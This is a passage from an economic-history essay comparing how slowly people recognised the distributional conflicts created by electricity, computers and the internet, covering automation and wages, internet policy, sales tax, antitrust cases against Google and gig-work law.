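Suppose a group of factory workers earns 60 percent of its pay in car parts and 40 percent in retail. Automation cuts the amount the car-parts industry pays workers from 60 cents of every dollar of its income to 48 cents, a fall of 20 percent.

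| | Car parts | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's pay | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Concentration in routine jobs | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in labor share due to automation | 20% | 5% |
| Product | 18% | 1% |

The factory workers' task displacement is 19 percent, which means roughly that machines took over tasks that had made up a fifth of their work. Suppose a group of supervisors earns the same shares of its pay in the same two industries, but is only half as concentrated in routine jobs as the average in both. Its task displacement is 0.6 × 0.5 × 20 plus 0.4 × 0.5 × 5, or 7 percent. If the theory is right, the factory workers' wages should have grown more slowly than the supervisors'.

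Acemoglu and Restrepo compared how much automation displaced each group of workers with how the group's wages changed between 1980 and 2016. Groups that did routine work in fast-automating industries fell behind, and their relative wage losses accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure. When the economists also let workers move and industries grow or shrink in their calculation, automation still explained a large part of the change.

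A labor share can fall for reasons other than machines, such as stronger employers or weaker unions. Acemoglu and Restrepo partly addressed this by calculating how much of each industry's fall was associated with its use of robots, specialized software and similar equipment. They also measured each group's exposure to falling labor shares regardless of what jobs its members did. In the example, that exposure is 0.6 × 20 plus 0.4 × 5, or 14 percent, for both the factory workers and the supervisors. The two groups should therefore have lost about equally if the car-parts company had simply become better at holding down everybody's pay. If machines were the cause, the factory workers should have lost more, and routine workers generally did lose more.

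Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that automation, and to a lesser degree moving work abroad, explained the pattern. Weaker unions and greater market power did not seem to play a major role.

The comparison with supervisors is persuasive, but it rules out the decline of unions less well than it rules out employers' power in general. Unions in the car industry mostly represented production workers, so a union's collapse would hurt people in routine jobs more than their supervisors, just as buying robots would. The same industries also faced strong foreign competition. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for these influences separately, but it is hard to be sure that any test can fully distinguish causes that affected the same people in the same decades.

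### The case for blaming policy

The rival explanation, given in an essay in The American Prospect, is that deregulation, globalization and a political turn toward markets in the late 1970s weakened collective bargaining and minimum wages, which had protected low-skilled workers from the full force of competition. With those protections weakened and more people competing for low-skill jobs, employers could pay less whether or not they bought computers.

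The share of private-sector workers who belonged to a union fell from about 17 percent in 1983 to about 6 percent in 2016. In 2011 the sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated that the decline in unions since 1973 explained about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men and a fifth among women. Their estimate includes the effect on nonunion workers, whose employers had often paid more, either to keep unions out or because union contracts had set a standard for fair pay.

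International comparisons also support this explanation. West German firms bought computers in the 1980s too, and DiNardo and Pischke found that German computer users earned about the same wage premium as American ones. But wage inequality grew much less that decade in West Germany, where unions negotiated pay for most workers. Technology alone can't easily explain that difference.

*Don't Blame the Robots* (2013) challenged the evidence about tasks. The paper was by Lawrence Mishel and Heidi Shierholz of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, and John Schmitt of the Center for Economic and Policy Research. They argued that middle-paid occupations had been shrinking since at least the 1950s, including in decades when wages were becoming more equal. Most of the rise in inequality was between people in the same occupation, and an occupation's growth poorly predicted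 the change in its wages. In the 2000s, low-paid service jobs grew but their pay stayed low, whereas one would expect it to rise if employers suddenly wanted more of that work.

These were serious objections to the version of the theory that counted jobs by occupation. Defenders answered that an occupation's average wage is hard to interpret when the people in it are changing. If a company automates most of its bookkeeping and keeps only its three best bookkeepers, their average pay could rise even though the technology hurt bookkeepers as a whole. Displaced bookkeepers may also take service jobs and push down wages there. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoided much of this problem by following groups defined by traits such as age and education, since a bookkeeper who takes a job in a shop stays in the same group.

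Between 1979 and 2017, American productivity grew much faster than the typical worker's pay. In 2021, Mishel and his colleague Josh Bivens estimated that about 55 percent of this gap came from weaker collective bargaining, globalization on terms that favored corporations, and unemployment that policymakers had allowed to stay too high. They thought other policies explained much of the rest.

This 55 percent and the 50 to 70 percent that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation are shares of different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why some groups of workers did worse than others, while Mishel and Bivens explain why typical pay fell behind productivity, a gap that also depends on how much income went to owners and top executives. Both figures could be roughly right, and neither is much use for checking the other.

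The policy estimate also has weaknesses. It adds up findings from separate studies, so it may count the same loss twice, for example if imports reduced wages partly by closing unionized factories. Economists who emphasize technology add that machines may have caused some of the decline in unions, because unions have less bargaining power when employers can automate. If so, attributing the whole loss to weaker unions leaves out technology's share, just as attributing it all to automation leaves out the policies that made it easier for employers to keep the savings.

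Slow productivity growth was another argument against blaming automation. The National Commission's 1966 test implied that output per hour would grow rapidly if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, and for most of the period after 1973 it didn't. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this test can fail. Suppose a company replaces a worker who costs $20 an hour with a machine that does the same work for $19. The company saves only 5 percent, but the worker loses the job and may have to accept much lower pay elsewhere. Many such changes could make wages much more unequal without raising productivity much. The Commission's test could help show whether paid work was about to disappear, but not whose pay would fall.

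### Newer evidence on both sides

Two more recent findings make it harder to treat technology and bargaining power as separate explanations. The first comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2025 study of automation and well-paid jobs, which attributed 52 percent of the increase in inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, close to their earlier result. But about a fifth of that effect came from firms automating jobs that had paid workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Unions are one reason some jobs pay more than the alternatives. If a strong union raises pay and the employer automates because of the higher wages, both bargaining and technology contribute to the workers' loss.

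David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay at the bottom grew so quickly after 2020 that it reversed about a third of the rise since 1980 in the gap between high-paid and low-paid workers. Employers were short of staff, and young workers without college degrees were quitting for better jobs. Computers were still as good at routine tasks as before, but the worker's best alternative, b in the wage formula from the first section, had risen. This shows that the wage structure could change quickly without a reversal in technology, though it doesn't show that earlier inequality came from weak bargaining.

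The technology explanation has the best evidence on which groups lost ground over the four decades to 2016. The policy explanation better accounts for the sudden drop at the bottom of the wage distribution in the early 1980s and for the differences between countries. *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality*, a 1999 handbook chapter by Katz and Autor, had already combined supply, demand and institutions such as unions and minimum wages in one framework. Most economists would accept some version of this framework, but they still disagree about how much each factor contributed. In *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, Goldin and Katz (2012) credited skill-biased technological change with most of the growth in demand for skills, but referred readers to Card and DiNardo for a contrasting view.

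Most of these studies compared workers with one another to explain why some earned more than others. Wiener had compared workers with their employers. Economists who study the labor share have also examined how workers and owners divide the gains, but that was not the main subject of the long dispute over computers and wages.

### Forty years to the first estimate

The first commercial computers appeared in 1951, and Krueger's estimate came 40 years later, in 1991. DiNardo and Pischke published the pencil result in 1997, and Card and DiNardo made their full case about timing in 2002. Autor, Levy and Murnane published their work on tasks in 2003, 52 years after the first commercial computers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo released the first version of their study in 2021, after 70 years.

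The 2003 study is the best candidate for a widely accepted measurement. Specialists on both sides have based arguments on its finding that computers replaced routine work, though they disagree about how much this affected wages. No estimate of technology's share of the total rise in inequality is as widely accepted.

Economists could hardly have linked computers to unequal wages much sooner. Inequality did not rise sharply until about 1980, and before then the growing supply of graduates hid the increase in demand for them. To test whether inequality followed computers, researchers needed a period in which the two diverged, which came only in the 1990s. Autor, Levy and Murnane needed two sets of job ratings made years apart, and Acemoglu and Restrepo needed decades of data on industries that automated at different speeds.

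But some of the delay was avoidable. The 1955 subcommittee had asked for better statistics on occupations, yet the government did not use its household survey to ask Americans whether they used a computer at work until October 1984, when about a quarter of them did.

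## The internet: from access and growth to the power of platforms

The US government began measuring inequality in internet access almost at once. In November 1994, a few months before it retired the public network backbone, it used its household survey to find out which Americans had computers and modems. But for many years it collected no comparable data on how much power online companies had over the people who sold, worked or shopped through them.

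American policymakers in the 1990s mostly discussed the internet in terms of access and growth, and conflicts that fit neither were easy to miss. A policy frame, or shared description of a problem, usually implies what would count as solving it. If the problem is that poor families lack the internet, the useful statistic is the share of them with a connection, and the solution is to connect the rest. Someone who sees the problem this way has little reason to find out what an online marketplace charges its sellers.

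### Counting the "have nots"

The survey questions came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (1995) sorted the "have nots" by income, race, age, education and region. *Falling Through the Net II* (1998) found that household computer ownership had grown everywhere, but that a "digital divide" by race and income remained. By the end of 1998, over 40 percent of American households owned a computer and a quarter had internet access, according to The IT Law Wiki. *Falling Through the Net* (1999), a summary of NTIA's third report by the education group IDRA, noted that the divide was still widening.

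Officials quickly investigated a real inequality, but lack of access is an unusually easy distributional problem to address politically, because it can be solved without hurting any powerful company. Families without a connection wanted one, and the companies selling connections wanted more customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Falling Through the Net* (2000) set the goal of giving all Americans the tools and skills they needed in the new economy, and did not present anyone as losing out. In the 1930s, by contrast, Congress addressed both access and corporate power when it paid for power lines to farms and broke up the utility holding companies within about a year of each other.

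### Leaving the market alone

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its internet policy, the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It had five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and industry should regulate itself where possible.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions, including new taxes.
3. Where governments do have to act, they should aim for simple rules that ensure competition, protect privacy and prevent fraud.
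4. Governments should recognize that the internet is unusual, and that the rules for telephones and broadcasting may not fit it.
5. Countries should treat the internet as a single global market.

In 1997, the White House expected online commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, but worried that governments would stifle it first. It argued that the technology was changing so fast that detailed rules would probably be out of date by the time they took effect. This was a reasonable argument, since a law written around the leading internet companies of 1997 would have been a poor fit for Google, which was founded in 1998.

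The administration wanted a worldwide agreement against internet tariffs quickly, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". It worried about people who would benefit from government restrictions, but showed much less concern that online companies might become entrenched themselves. It attributed the internet's success partly to its "decentralized nature" and expected widespread competition. Anyone who expects thousands of independent sellers to compete is unlikely to ask what happens if most of them come to depend on one search engine.

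The Framework made recommendations in nine areas, from electronic payments to technical standards, none of which was about work. The summary predicted "millions of high paying jobs" but didn't discuss who would set the terms of those jobs.

### Three early critics

In his 1984 essay "Mythinformation", the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the belief that computers would make society more equal by giving everyone information. He thought it depended on several doubtful steps: that people lack information, that information is the same as knowledge, that knowledge gives people power, and that spreading it therefore makes power more equal. Winner expected computers to strengthen organizations that were already strong. A citizen with a home computer can look up more facts, but a large corporation or government agency can do much more with them because it has staff, money and authority.

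In 1995 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who taught media studies in London, published "The Californian Ideology". They argued that Silicon Valley had combined the counterculture's dislike of authority with a faith in free markets, and had forgotten that public money paid for much of the early development of computers and the internet. They also pointed to the poverty near the technology companies, and to skilled workers at those companies who were well paid but had short contracts and little job security.

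The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig gave the most direct reply to the Framework in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He argued that the internet had no fixed nature, because software determines what people can do online and whoever writes the software can change it. If companies could make money by identifying and tracking users, they would build systems to do it, and the decentralization that the White House admired could disappear without anyone passing a law.

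These warnings were good but hard to act on. Winner wrote about computers in general, eleven years before the commercial internet. Lessig was more concerned with speech, privacy and copyright than with wages or market shares. None of the three offered a number that an official could check every year, as NTIA could check the share of households with a modem. Critics of technology also had an image problem. Their work tends to bring to mind "loom-smashing Luddites", according to a report in Columbia Journalism Review.

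### More broadband and wider pay gaps

Treating the internet as a question of access implied that connecting more people and places would narrow the gaps between them. Economists later tested this, and the best-known studies found little evidence that wage gaps had narrowed.

In "The Internet and Local Wages" (2012), Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein compared American counties between 1995 and 2000. Business use of advanced internet technology was associated with faster wage growth in only about 6 percent of counties, which already had high incomes, large and well-educated populations, and many firms that relied on computers. It accounted for over half of the difference in wage growth between these counties and the rest. Many people had expected the internet to help remote places most, because it makes distance less important. The economists called the pattern a puzzle. It is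 only a correlation, since booming counties may have had other advantages.

"The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet" (2015), by Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad, has better evidence on cause and effect. In the 2000s a Norwegian public program extended broadband across the country, but its limited budget meant that some places got it years before others, for reasons that had little to do with their local firms. The paper uses these differences in timing to estimate how broadband affected workers. Broadband improved the pay and job prospects of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. It seemed to help people do abstract, nonroutine work and to replace people in routine tasks, as Autor, Levy and Murnane had found for computers.

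A program that spread access therefore widened a pay gap. Norwegians may still have been right to want it, because wages measure only some of what people get from an internet connection. These estimates came 17 and 20 years after the commercial internet began, and they cover the internet only as a tool that firms use, so they don't measure the effects of one company owning the platform where others do business.

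### When did the press turn critical?

Researchers have tried to measure journalists' shift from admiring technology companies to criticizing them. They date it differently from one popular account, which says it came after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that generally opposes new regulation of technology. Its report *Why So Sad?* (ITIF 2017) analyzed 250 articles from three major newspapers, published between 1986 and 2013. Coverage was largely favorable in the 1980s and early 1990s but gradually became more pessimistic from the mid-1990s, about two decades before the election. The share of quoted comments from civil-society groups that were critical of technology rose from about 46 percent in the 1980s and 1990s to 77 percent afterward.

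The sample is small, at about nine articles a year. ITIF's *A More Critical Tech Press Crucial to Technological Progress* (2017) explains that the sample came only from newspapers that existed for the whole period, which left out new technology websites. Bill Bennett's *Journalists too mean to tech companies* (2017) objected that ITIF was an industry think tank complaining about reporters who served their readers. That is a good reason to doubt ITIF's view that the criticism was excessive, but a weaker reason to doubt the date.

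BuzzFeed News' *Here's What The Facebook Media Backlash Really Looks Like* describes a much larger sample. The researcher Joe Hovde collected over 87,000 articles about Facebook from 2006 to 2018 and had a computer score how negative or positive their words were, from −5 to +5. In the *New York Times*, positive language declined steadily for a decade, and negative language rose steeply in late 2016. Coverage in the *Guardian* soured years earlier.

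Hovde's scores are a crude measure of what journalists thought of Facebook. Common negative words in the *Times* articles included "killed" and "died", which probably often described events people had discussed on Facebook. The word "fake" scored −3, so any article about fake news looked hostile. The most frequent positive word in *USA Today* was "like", which is also the name of Facebook's best-known button. Hovde also warned that he had little data from before 2010.

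Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studied technology journalism at the University of Southern California, dates the turning point to 2017. USC Annenberg's *The reboot of tech PR* describes how reporters moved that year from product launches to scandals, including Russian election meddling on Facebook and sexual harassment at Uber. It also suggests why earlier coverage was gentler, citing a reporter's complaint at a 2014 industry debate that companies invited friendly journalists to events and left out critics. The argument relies heavily on the 2017 scandals, though, and scandals draw critical coverage in any year.

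The dates are easier to reconcile if we look at what journalists were criticizing. The criticism in ITIF's articles from the mid-1990s onward was about lost jobs, environmental damage and less face-to-face contact. Pew Charitable Trusts' *When Technology Makes Headlines* (2010) examined 437 prominent stories from 2009 and 2010 and found that nearly two in ten dealt with risks, especially to privacy and children. Few people were writing about monopoly yet. *Framing Big Tech* (Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, 2021) searched American news databases and found 222 stories with "Big Tech" in the headline or first paragraph in 2016, and 3,872 in 2020. Over the same period, stories that paired the phrase with "antitrust" rose from at most one to 857. So criticism of technology started in the 1990s, but the press began to treat a few companies' power as a major conflict only around 2017.

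### The sales tax that online shoppers didn't pay

State officials had noticed a conflict over sales tax much sooner. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided *Quill*, a case about an office-supply company that sold by mail to customers in North Dakota. The Court ruled that a state could not make a seller collect sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a store or warehouse. It added that Congress could change this rule.

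Suppose a television cost $1,000 and the sales tax was 8 percent. A local shop had to charge $1,080, while a website based in another state could charge $1,000. The online buyer still legally owed their home state $80 in "use tax", but hardly anyone paid it, so the state lost revenue and the website could undercut the shop.

Jeff Bezos told an interviewer in 1996 that he had wanted to start Amazon in a small state because the company would have to charge tax to customers in any state where it had a presence.

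Congress acted quickly, but mostly to protect online commerce from taxes. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states for three years from creating new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online sales. This was close to what the Framework had recommended, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. Many people thought the Act had made online shopping tax-free, although the real obstacle to collecting sales tax was *Quill*. The Act also set up a commission to study internet taxation, but in 2000 it fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to make formal recommendations.

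Early estimates of the lost sales tax were much too high. In 2001 the economists Donald Bruce and William Fox projected that state and local governments would lose about $55 billion in 2011. In 2009 they and LeAnn Luna put the loss for 2012 at about $11 billion, partly because online sales had grown more slowly than forecast during the internet boom. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office estimated that states and localities could collect another $8 billion to $13 billion a year if they could tax all remote sales, or roughly 2 to 4 percent of their sales tax revenue.

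In 2013, the Senate passed a bill to let states collect the tax, but the House never voted on it. South Dakota then passed a law that openly conflicted with *Quill* so that it could ask the Court to reconsider. In *Wayfair* (2018), the Court overturned *Quill* by five votes to four. The majority thought the old rule made little sense in an online economy and gave remote sellers an unfair advantage.

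Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that Congress should decide. States could already collect about 80 percent of the tax, since Amazon and other large sellers had opened warehouses across the country. He also worried that small sellers would have to deal with thousands of local tax rules. Texas, for example, taxed plain deodorant but not deodorant with antiperspirant. South Dakota had partly answered this objection by exempting companies that sold little in the state.

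*Wayfair* came 23 years after the commercial internet began. Governors, shopkeepers and Amazon's founder had known about the conflict for most of that time. The conflict lasted because the Court had left the decision to Congress, which didn't make one.

### Low prices and market power

American officials could see some kinds of market power even in the 1990s. In May 1998, ten months after the White House published the Framework, the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on nearly all personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened Microsoft's position because programs that worked through a browser might run on any operating system. The government accused Microsoft of using its control over computer makers to push Netscape out.

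In 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. The next year, an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but overturned the breakup order, and the new Bush administration settled the case. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni write that most people considered the penalties a failure, though some observers believe they made Microsoft less aggressive toward later rivals.

Antitrust law was harder to apply to the next generation of companies. Since the late 1970s, American courts had mostly asked whether a company's conduct hurt consumers, usually by raising prices. Google's search engine was free, and Amazon was famous for low prices. In January 2017 Lina Khan, then a law student at Yale, argued in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" that this test missed how platforms gain power. A platform can accept low profits for years while sellers come to depend on it. It can then raise their fees,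 or use data from their sales to compete with them, while shoppers still see low prices. Khan suggested either tightening antitrust rules or regulating dominant platforms somewhat like power companies.

Defenders of the existing test replied that low prices are a real benefit, and that without a clear measure of harm, judges might protect inefficient companies from better ones. This concern is reasonable, since nearly every successful company hurts its competitors. But sellers and workers can be harmed as well as consumers, and a test based only on consumer prices will often miss their lost income. In 2021 Khan became chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which had investigated the electric holding companies almost a century earlier.

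The European Union chose to write rules in advance. It had opened an investigation into Google's shopping search in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, but the last appeal didn't end until 2024. Under the Digital Markets Act of 2022, the EU designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", mainly by size and number of users. A gatekeeper may not unfairly rank its own products above its competitors', or use private data from the businesses on its platform to compete with them. The EU can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

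### Google keeps its businesses

American enforcers went back to court instead, with two large cases against Google.

| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Government sued | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Judge found an illegal monopoly | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| What the government wanted Google to sell | The Chrome browser | Its ad exchange and its tool for publishers |
| Judge refused to order the sale | September 2025 | September 2026 |
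| Length of the restrictions | Six years | Six years |

In the search case, Google had paid companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Mulholland (2026) replied for Google in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to. The government thinks the penalties were too weak and wants an appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* that Google could otherwise buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

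The advertising case concerned the software that sells ad space on websites. When a page loads, an exchange runs an instant auction among advertisers. Google owned the leading exchange, the tool that publishers used to offer space on it, and a popular tool for buying ads. Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google illegally tied the first two together. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she has now ordered Google to let competing exchanges connect to its publisher tool on equal terms. But she thought a breakup would be too complex, noted that the government had no buyer lined up, and expected that AI might disrupt the market anyway. Montoya objects that the stability the judge was protecting came from a monopolist's control of the market. The government worries that Google could hide new favoritism in its algorithms.

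Investors do not seem to expect much change. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the stock of Google's parent rose 45 percent in the year after the search ruling, though enthusiasm about AI accounts for some of that. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up a major technology company. The third was against Facebook's owner, Meta. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. Congress ordered the breakup of the electric holding companies by statute, whereas these judges had to decide whether a general antitrust law required something so drastic.

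### Who employs a delivery rider?

As antitrust became the main story about technology companies, their workers received less attention. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni compared 305 American news stories from the six months after December 2019 with 414 from the last three months of 2020. The share about antitrust rose from 44 percent to over 90 percent, while the number about regulating gig work or minimum wages fell from 44 stories to 14.

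Delivery and ride-hailing apps usually classify their workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or sick pay. But the app may set their pay, assign their work and suspend their accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 French delivery workers who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas and found that an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of them at least once. Almost half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. In other countries, drivers accepted rides they thought were unsafe because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings. These findings come from campaigners for the workers, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to answer such surveys.

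Economists have found similar weakness in online work. In 2020 Arindrajit Dube and colleagues studied Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated that an employer who cut pay by 10 percent would lose only about 1 percent of its workers. That is fewer than one would expect, since workers can easily switch to other tasks. It seems workers can have little bargaining power even when they have many alternatives in principle.

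Courts responded before legislatures did. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the delivery company Glovo was an employer, and British and Dutch courts reached similar conclusions about Uber in 2021, according to World Politics Review. An Italian court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalized riders who missed shifts, even when they were sick or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to fire drivers. Such decisions can be expensive, but each usually covers one company in one country.

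The European Commission proposed a general law on platform work in December 2021. A little over two years later, the French, German, Greek and Estonian governments blocked a deal that the other 23 member states had supported (EU Reporter, *Protections for delivery riders, taxi drivers and carers*). The compromise that followed let each country decide when a worker counts as an employee (Fortune, 2024). The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024, 29 years after the start of the commercial internet but only about 14 years after ride-hailing apps appeared.

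The directive presumes that workers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may suspend or fire a worker. Companies must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private way to communicate. These rules address Wiener's 1949 question about the terms on which people would work alongside machines more directly than any law on sales tax or search engines.

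EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. Only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Germany had not even published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) points out a further problem in Germany, where food delivery platforms often use subcontractors. A rider there can already be an employee, but of a small company hired by the platform rather than of the platform itself.

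## The delays compared, date by date

The length of the delay depends on which milestone and which conflict one counts. Congress passed its law against electric holding companies 53 years after Pearl Street opened, and the European Union passed its rules for large platforms 27 years after the start of the commercial internet. Other choices give lags of five years, four years and minus two years, so the drop from 53 to 27 may not show progress.

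The table below measures each delay from first commercial use and follows one conflict per technology: control of the power companies, the effect of computers on jobs and pay, and the power of online platforms.

| Milestone | Electricity, from 1882 | Computers, from 1951 | Internet, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | Baker's book, 1889: 7 years | Wiener's letter, 1949: −2 years | Lessig's book, 1999: 4 years |
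| First official inquiry | First federal inquiry, 1925: 43 years | Congressional hearings, 1955: 4 years | EU investigation of Google, 2010: 15 years |
| First widely accepted measurement | Federal Trade Commission findings, by 1935: 53 years | First influential wage studies, 1991–92: about 41 years; study of routine tasks, 2003: 52 years | None yet |
| First binding response in law | Massachusetts board, 1887: 5 years; first wave of state commissions, 1907: 25 years; holding company act, 1935: 53 years | Retraining act, 1962: 11 years | Digital Markets Act, 2022: 27 years |

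Wiener's lag is negative because he wrote before anyone could buy a computer. For electricity, the delay to the first binding law could be 5, 25 or 53 years. The 5 years run to the Massachusetts board, which some historians consider merely advisory. Readers who agree with them would use the 25 years to the state commissions, and those who care mainly about the companies' owners would use 53. The shortest and longest of these delays differ by 48 years, more than any two technologies in that row do.

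The delays also depend on which conflict is chosen. For the effect of electricity on factory workers, the first official inquiry came after 46 years and the first influential measurement after 116. For internet access, official counting began shortly before the starting date.

### Moving the starting date

The next table takes one late milestone for each technology and counts from three different dates.

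| Counting from | Electricity to the 1935 act | Computers to the wage studies of about 1992 | Internet to the 2022 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1882: 53 years | 1951: 41 years | 1995: 27 years |
| Use by half of factories or households | 1919: 16 years | 2000: −8 years | 2001: 21 years |
| First measurable harm | About 1924: 11 years | About 1980: 12 years | 2008: 14 years |

For electricity, "half" means that electric motors supplied half of factory power. For computers and the internet, it means that half of American households had them, which computers reached only in 2000, according to PYMNTS's *Gen AI*. The dates for the harms are less exact. For electricity, the date is 1924, by which time companies that belonged to holding companies produced three-quarters of American electricity. For computers, it is around 1980, when wage inequality began to rise sharply. For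 the internet, it is 2008, when Google began favoring its own shopping service in Europe, for which the EU later fined it.

The internet's law came about twice as fast as electricity's when counted from first use, but more slowly when counted from 50 percent adoption. This is partly because newer technologies have tended to spread faster. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of American households took about 40 years to get there around 1900, and about 17 years around 2000. A shorter lag from first use may therefore mean only that the conflicts arose sooner.

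The last row is weak evidence that people take about a dozen years to respond to a real harm, because most of the harm dates come from the same inquiries and studies that ended the lags. A harm that nobody investigated would have no date. The row also mixes two laws with a research finding. At least one lag was much longer. AT&T began replacing its telephone operators on a large scale around 1920, and Feigenbaum and Gross published their measurement of what happened to those women in 2024.

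A later starting date also makes the warnings look more farsighted. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a study based on American surveys, compares technologies starting from their first mass-market products. If computers are dated from the IBM PC in 1981, the wage studies appeared only 11 years later, but Wiener's warning came 32 years before the starting date.

### What three overlapping cases can support

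Three cases are enough to disprove the claim that people always notice these conflicts late, but far too few to give an average delay that would apply to the next technology.

The cases are also not independent. The internet runs on computers, which run on electricity, and people carried ideas from one case to the next, as when Khan suggested regulating platforms somewhat like power companies. Most of the evidence is American, but the last cell of the first table is European, and that cell would be empty in an American version. The table also leaves out any conflicts that people still haven't noticed, which makes the lags look shorter than they really are.

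Even with those limits, the dates help test the three readings of the record. Warnings came 7 years after the starting date for electrification, 2 years before it for computers and 4 years after it for the internet, which is too early to fit the reading that people simply saw the conflicts late. That reading works only for particular conflicts, such as the Swedish strikes, where hardly anyone seems to have described electricity's role at the time.

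The second reading, that people saw the conflicts early and then misread them or set them aside, fits computers best, since about 42 years passed between Wiener's letter and the first influential estimate of the effect on wages. It fits electricity less well, because cities and states kept acting against the power companies, though the companies kept outgrowing them.

Some evidence also supports the third reading, that people become alarmed before the harm arrives and overestimate it. The mass unemployment that people feared in the 1950s and 1960s never came, and the early forecasts of lost sales tax were several times too high. But the main evidence for this reading is much older.

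### Two and a half centuries of alarm

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, make the strongest case that alarm about new technology comes before the harm. They trace three worries from the eighteenth century onward: that machines will take people's jobs, that working with machines will degrade people, and that invention will run out.

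In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see machines such as sawmills, because he expected them to put thousands of people out of work. Yet Mokyr and colleagues find that the Industrial Revolution did not cause large-scale technological unemployment. Workers complained about long factory hours, which suggests that work was not running out. The riots of the period were only partly about machines. The Luddites of Nottingham, who broke textile machinery from 1811, were more concerned about low wages and working practices than about the machines. The Captain Swing rioters of 1830–32, who attacked threshing machines on farms, were also angry about cheap Irish labor.

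The predictions were wrong because the machines of the time could replace only some human abilities, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. More importantly, inventors created new products as well as cheaper ways of making old ones. People who try to predict employment can't list the jobs that new products will create, even if they can list the ones that a machine threatens. For example, a handloom weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, a job that no economist of 1800 could have included in a forecast.

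Mokyr and colleagues also point out that these worries have often returned when growth was weak, as in the 1930s and the 1970s. The alarm may therefore reflect the economy more than the technology. The American automation debate, for example, peaked when unemployment was high and faded when unemployment fell. Some of the predictions were specific enough to check. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader who thought that within thirty years, or by 2025, as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce might be needed to make all the goods people wanted.

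The worry that invention would run out has also proved largely unfounded. In 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the important laws of physics had all been discovered. The worry about degrading work was better founded, and Mokyr and colleagues accept that early factories were dangerous and took away people's control over their time.

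They also concede that, by many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. A weaver who predicted in 1810 that machines would ruin weavers could therefore have been right about the rest of his life, even if his grandchildren were much richer.

### The weavers and the spinners

Machines reached cotton spinning first, from about 1770. They made yarn so cheap that demand for weavers soared, and many former spinners took up weaving. Economists who had watched this happen reasonably thought other machines would do as little damage. One of them, David Ricardo, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but in 1821 he published a chapter saying he had changed his mind.

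In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think the handloom weavers probably influenced Ricardo. A weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers earned about 120 throughout. A parliamentary committee later worked out how much food a weaver's weekly pay could buy. Averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, that amount fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. But about 240,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1820, partly because there was little other work nearby.

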